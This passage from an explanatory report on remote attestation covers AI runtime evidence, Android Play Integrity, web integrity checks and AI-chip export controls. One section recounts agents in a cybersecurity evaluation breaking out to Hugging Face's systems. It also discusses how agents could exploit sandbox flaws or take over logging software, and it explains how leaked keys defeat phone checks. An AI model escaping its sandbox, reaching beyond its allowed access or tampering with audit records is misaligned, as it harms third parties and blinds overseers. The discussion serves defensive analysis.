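Reports conflict on who hosts the technical work on TRACE. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, as did TII (2026) and Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*. But a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* states that all mentions of CoSAI had since been removed from the Linux Foundation's and OPAQUE's statements. In June, the project had planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation. A company deciding whether to adopt the format should find out who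 can change it.

### The argument from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OPAQUE cited the incident on the day of the TRACE announcement. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE argued that written policies and settings for a sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a program) don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did.

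OPAQUE is right that a written policy is poor evidence of what happened, but it also sells products that provide better evidence. Whether attestation helps prevent an escape depends on how it happens.

Suppose a laboratory approves a sandbox that lets agents reach only one internal server, for downloading software packages. An engineer mistakenly loads an older configuration that allows access to the whole Internet. Its hash doesn't match that of the approved configuration, so a gate that checks the hash before the evaluation starts would catch the mistake. Attestation is well suited to catching this kind of error.

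Now suppose the engineer loads the approved configuration, but the package server has a flaw that lets an agent pass requests through to the Internet. Every hash matches, the quote is genuine, and the evaluation starts. The agents find the flaw and use it to reach the Internet. The attestation correctly identified the settings the machine had loaded, but nobody had established that those settings could contain the agents.

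To learn that, the laboratory would have to attack the sandbox, using people or systems at least as capable as the agents it plans to hold there. Ordinary test runs wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that the hospital's thousand sample bookings weren't. Attestation would still help by showing that the sandbox in use is the one the laboratory attacked.

In TII's announcement, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, makes the broader claim that even if people can't predict how future models reason, they can control what the models are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". A signed record can help with the proof. After a break-in, investigators could use it to work out which agents had called which tools, and the victim wouldn't have to take the laboratory's word for it. The control has to come from a policy the agents can't get round.

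The record is also reliable only while the agents can't reach the software that writes it. If they took over that software, every later entry would be doubtful, like the entries that follow a malicious boot loader's entry in a TPM's log. A record of the evaluation machine wouldn't cover programs the agents started on somebody else's computer.

Demanding such records from visiting agents would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks in through a security flaw bypasses the admission check.

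## Attestation required by platforms and governments

The scheduling company agreed to the hospital's gate when it signed a contract. People who buy a phone sign no such agreement, but a banking app may still block them for installing a different operating system. This kind of gate is directed at the machine's owner, who has the machine at home, plenty of time and sometimes a good reason to get around the check.

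### What an Android app learns about a phone

Play Integrity, Google's service for checking Android phones, follows the passport model. When an app requests a verdict, Google's software on the phone gathers evidence and sends it to Google's servers, which return a signed and encrypted token for the app's own server to read. A bank that uses the service therefore relies on Google as its verifier. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the bank learns whether the app is an unmodified version that Google Play recognises, whether the user got it from Google Play, and whether it is running on a genuine certified device.

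Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three device verdicts, all of which have required hardware-backed evidence since May 2025:

| Verdict | What the phone has to show |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | It is a physical Android device that supports key attestation. The owner may have unlocked the bootloader and changed the operating system. |
| Device integrity | Its bootloader is locked, and it runs a certified image from its manufacturer. |
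| Strong integrity | It meets the device level and has had security updates in the past year. |

Google says the service doesn't block anyone by itself. A developer can ask the owners of less trusted phones for extra verification, group them on one game server, or deny them access.

Play Integrity builds on hardware key attestation, which any app can also use directly. The phone's protected hardware signs a certificate that records whether the bootloader is locked, whose key signed the operating system and how recent its security patches are. The app's server checks that the certificate chain leads to Google's root. The certificate identifies the operating system by its publisher's key, so a bank doesn't have to add a new reference value after every update, unlike the hospital, which checks hashes.

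Most apps use neither method. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 Android apps, downloaded in April 2025, for signs of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, and found no sign of either in about 90 per cent. Among 12,847 apps with "bank" in their package names, only 321 (2.5 per cent) referred to Play Integrity. Another 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never depended on the check for anything important or let users in when it fails. Direct use of key attestation is rarer still. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested it for 0.98 per cent of the keys they created.

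### How leaked keys let altered phones pass

Phone makers traditionally installed attestation keys at the factory, in a package called a keybox. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that many phones had to share each key, because a key unique to one phone would have let apps track its owner. Anyone who has a leaked key can therefore imitate any phone in the production batch that shares it.

Some makers caused the leaks themselves. According to A-SIT Plus, phones sold to customers can contain an unencrypted keybox meant for testing, which anyone able to extract it can copy. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes a maker whose firmware updates included the decryption keys for a keybox. Attackers have also used flaws in phones' TEEs to extract keys. With a leaked key, software on an altered phone can sign a report that falsely describes the phone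 as locked and certified.

A-SIT Plus, which sells attestation software, thinks these keys mostly help people who tinker with their own phones. A criminal who wants to rob thousands of bank customers would need a steady supply of working keys, and phishing is cheaper. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims instead that leaked keys enable fraud in online identity checks. Licel sells early warnings about such keys, so it has an interest in the threat being large.

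### Revoking and replacing the keys

Google publishes a list of revoked keys, which each app's server has to check. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of the leak's discovery. It can take longer if Google can securely give the affected phones new keys, or if revoking the old one would affect many people. Suppose 100,000 phones share a key and 200 altered phones use a copy of it. Revoking the key blocks the 200 altered phones, but banking apps may also stop working on the other 100,000.

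As with stolen server keys, those several days start only when somebody finds the leak. Licel says it detects misused keys two months earlier on average, though that figure needs independent confirmation.

Google's longer-term answer is Remote Key Provisioning. Each phone generates its own key pair in protected hardware, and the factory records only the public key. Google's server later uses that key to identify the phone and sends it short-lived certificates over the Internet. Manufacturers hold no private keys that could leak, and Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting any other phone.

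The change has been slow. The Android Developers Blog (2022) said that Android 13 would make the new scheme mandatory. Google now says that phones launched with Android 16 support only this scheme, which implies that factory keys remained an option until then. In February 2026, phones with the new scheme began to receive certificates under a new Google root, and they were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Older phones with factory keys can't switch and will stay on the old root indefinitely, so Bayton advises services to keep accepting both roots. A bank that rejected all factory keys would lose the customers who own those phones.

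Relay attacks, in which an altered phone has another phone answer for it, can also survive remote provisioning. In the attack Guardsquare describes, the answering phone may hold a leaked key, which its owner can let others use without revealing it, or it may have a start-up flaw that makes it report a locked bootloader when the owner has changed the system. Guardsquare expects only the second version to keep working once factory keys are gone. But Quarkslab has demonstrated a relay in which the answering phone is unmodified and holds no leaked key. An app's server can check whether one phone's key appears on several different models, which would catch a relay that serves many phones but perhaps not one that serves a single phone.

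### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, four Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. A page would ask the browser for a token about its device and software. The browser would get the token from an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, and the website would check the token's signature and decide how to respond. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake ad clicks and cheating in games.

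Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, and the browser company Brave said it wouldn't support it. Anyone can write a browser that follows the web's public standards, but under this system a site could limit access to browsers and operating systems approved by a few large companies. Critics also feared that sites would use the system to turn away people who block ads, even though the proposal didn't list browser extensions as something to report.

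The engineers had expected some of this and considered making attesters withhold the token from a small share of approved devices, to discourage sites from refusing every visitor without one. This would protect unusual browsers only if sites responded to the incentive, and it would also make bots harder to distinguish from honest visitors without tokens.

Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and announced a narrower check for media pages embedded in Android apps. Device checks have still reached the web in other ways. IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS accusa l'attestazione hardware di favorire i monopoli* describes Apple's Private Access Tokens, which let users prove to a site that their device is legitimate without revealing who they are. According to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*, Google's reCAPTCHA, a widely used test for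 telling people from bots, may prompt some visitors to scan a code with a phone. GrapheneOS, which develops a hardened version of Android, says the phone must be an iPhone or a certified Android device.

### Securing a machine against its owner

This dispute began with the TPM. In 2002 and 2003, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that trusted computing would transfer control of a PC from its owner to software and media companies. For example, a music company could refuse to send songs to any computer that let its owner copy them.

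David Safford of IBM replied in 2002 that the owner could switch the TPM off, and that it was poorly suited to enforcing copyright because it wasn't built to resist an owner with physical access. That was a fair description of the chip, but an off switch is of little use once the services an owner needs require a quote. His second argument also depends on the hardware being weak against owners, and designers of later systems have tried to remove that weakness.

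In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise that would let a physically present owner make the machine attest to any configuration they chose. Attestation would still reveal an intruder's changes to the owner, but outside companies could not use it against the owner. However, the override would also let any owner attest falsely to others. The scheduling company owns or rents its server, so the hospital could not rely on its gate to check that company, which is the party it most needs to check.

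A better argument for the phone checks than Safford's is that a bank may have to repay a customer whose account a thief empties, so it has a legitimate interest in the device that sends a payment order. That justifies some check, but it doesn't determine which phones should pass.

#### Lock-out of lawful alternatives

GrapheneOS keeps the bootloader locked and verifies the operating system at start-up, but it fails the device integrity check because Google hasn't certified its system image. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects reports that, from mid-October 2026, the app intermittently blocked payments on GrapheneOS phones while still showing the account. The bank had made no announcement by 8 November.

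*GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports a similar dispute with Revolut, a financial company that cited security. GrapheneOS pointed out that Revolut's app still supports Android 9, which dates from 2018. The device verdict also doesn't require a recent security update, so a phone with two-year-old patches can pass while a fully patched GrapheneOS phone fails. A bank should find this hard to defend on security grounds.

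Banks can use attestation without locking out GrapheneOS. The project publishes the fingerprints of its signing keys, and a bank can add them to its approved list and use hardware key attestation directly. IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche* reports that about a dozen banking apps now explicitly accept the system. The project estimates that roughly 90 per cent of banking apps already worked on it, which fits MacDonald and Herwig's finding that few banking apps check attestation.

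#### Loss of privacy

Every Play Integrity check goes through Google's servers, so Google can learn which apps request checks and when. Google says the 2025 changes cut the device signals it has to collect for a standard verdict by about 90 per cent. Direct key attestation does not depend on Google for each request, only for downloads of the revocation list.

Better cryptography can reduce this problem a good deal, as Apple's tokens do by hiding the user's identity. It does not help people with unapproved phones, because they do not receive a token.

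#### Power over the approved list

In March 2026, several European companies proposed an alternative to Google's list. According to Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?*, the phone maker Volla and its partners want to certify one another's systems through an open-source service called UnifiedAttestation. GrapheneOS, which might have gained from a rival to Google's check, opposed the plan because companies would again be approving their own products and excluding others. Hardwareluxx's *Android ohne Google* describes GrapheneOS's counter-proposal, in which banks and public bodies would publish security requirements and any system could seek independent certification.

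That seems the better arrangement, though a volunteer project may struggle to pay for certification after each major release. The choice matters more when a government service adopts the check, because citizens can't switch governments the way customers can change banks. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* objects to a plan in the European Union's specification for an age-verification app to rely on Google's and Apple's checks.

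### AI chips that report on their owners

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of these chips. Several proposals would use the chips themselves to help enforce the restrictions.

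*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the controls into the chip. In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, deals mainly with location. NVIDIA has imposed its own requirement, based on a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence.

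| Proposal | What is attested | To whom | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secure, Governable Chips* | The chip's location, facts about its work, or a current licence | A regulator or the chip maker | The chip could slow down or stop when its licence runs out |
| Flexible guarantees | That the chip's work follows agreed rules | Whoever agreed the rules, possibly several governments | A separate processor blocks the work |
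| Chip Security Act | Location | The exporter, which reports suspected diversion to the US Commerce Department | No lawful export without a location check, but the chip keeps working |
| NVIDIA's requirement | The chip's identity and location | NVIDIA, and US export inspectors | NVIDIA has disclosed no penalties |

The licences work much like the leases on decryption keys for model weights, except that the chip itself stops working when the lease ends. Flexible guarantees add a second processor beside the AI chip to check the data going in and out of the chip against the rules. For example, two governments could agree a limit on the size of training runs and each inspect the open-source code that enforces it. A protective enclosure surrounds both processors and is meant to make them unusable if somebody opens it.

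### Location checks and the state of the bills

The Chip Security Act as introduced would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, a July 2025 draft amendment, would accept on-site audits, certifications by a US-based company that keeps control of the chips, or a ping-based check.

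In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in ms) / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. This timing check stops the relay that works between phones, because forwarding the challenge to a distant chip takes too long. It doesn't stop somebody who has extracted the chip's key, because a cheap computer in Singapore could then answer while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

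The audits and certifications don't require the chip to sign anything. A certification is a company's statement about its own equipment, so it warrants the same caution as a laptop's report of its own security posture, although a company faces penalties for lying to the government.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. In July, a news item republished by Sen. Jim Banks's office as *Tech* (2026) said the bill would be included in a broad amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that on 23 November the House's version of the defence bill still lacked comparable chip-export provisions. A week later, lawmakers were still trying to attach the chip bills, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so the location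 requirement was not yet law.

In March 2026, the chip industry's US trade association called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relates that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

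According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), NVIDIA also objected that remote off switches would give hackers a way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text can't be read as requiring such a switch. That is a good reply for a location check, but NVIDIA's objection has more force against operating licences, because anyone who stole the licensing key or blocked renewals might be able to halt a country's data centres.

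On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on each server that sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation and the two after it, but offers cryptographic attestation only for the newer two. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) adds that the readings include network delay, which helps confirm the server's location. The owner of a Hopper server administers the machine that runs the reporting program, as the laptop users of 2007 did.

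Providers may have a commercial reason to cooperate even without stated penalties. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners.

A chip's true location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there would pass a location check. A separate Commerce Department rule addresses part of this problem. According to Kasanmascheff, the rule has been in force since 19 November and requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. Enforcing it depends on customer records, which a ping can't check.

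### Testing the chip proposals against the phone record

Phone owners defeated attestation with keys that manufacturers had mishandled, and chip owners would have more money at stake. Researchers have already used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers. Proponents respond, first, that chips needn't share keys. NVIDIA gives each data-centre GPU its own identity key, so a thief who extracts one can impersonate only that chip.

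Suppose extracting the key from each chip takes $5,000 of skilled labour. Smuggling 1,000 chips past a ping check would cost $5 million, whereas one leaked keybox can serve any number of phones. The smuggler might still pay if each chip sold for $20,000 above its legal price. A flaw that lets attackers extract keys using only software, like the one in AMD's Milan processors, could eliminate almost all of the labour.

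Separate keys also make revocation less harmful. Under the Chip Security Act, however, revoking a smuggled chip's certificate doesn't switch the chip off, so it can keep training models without passing another check. A chip that needed a renewable licence to run would stop at the next renewal date, unless its owner had disabled the part that enforces the licence.

The bill would apply before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already installed abroad could stay there without a location check. These older chips would matter less each year as data centres replaced them with ones that do more work for the same electricity, but experience with phones suggests that replacement may take a long time.

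Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish chip owners who need to hide physical tampering from those who don't care who knows. A company that wants to keep buying chips needs to hide it, so an enclosure that shows damage may be enough if inspectors visit. Only an enclosure that makes the chip useless when tampered with would stop a government that has decided to break an agreement openly. The 2025 papers on flexible guarantees describe designs for such enclosures but don't report attacks on a finished one, so it isn't known how long one would withstand a well-funded laboratory.

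Inspection is easier for AI chips than for phones because large numbers of them sit in a few buildings. Suppose an operator has smuggled out 5 per cent of a data centre's 10,000 chips and left dummies in their place. An inspector who checks *s* chips at random misses all the dummies with a probability of about 0.95ˢ. With 60 chips, that is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Each chip should sign a fresh challenge while the inspector is connected directly to it, since a dummy can carry a copied serial number. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says NVIDIA plans physical inspections after delivery. They would help most if somebody other than the seller chose the sample, because NVIDIA earns money from the customers it would be inspecting.

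### Models that anyone can download

None of these gates can restrict access to weights that a developer has already published. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 35 gigabytes. Anyone can copy that file and run it on two consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, without attesting the configuration or getting a key from a key broker.

The hospital can still keep an agent built on those weights out of its records, because it controls the records. Rules on large clusters could also limit how many copies somebody runs at once, or prevent them from training a more capable successor. But the owner of the two graphics cards can remove the safety training from the published model and run the model at home, and attestation by chips in a licensed data centre doesn't prevent this.
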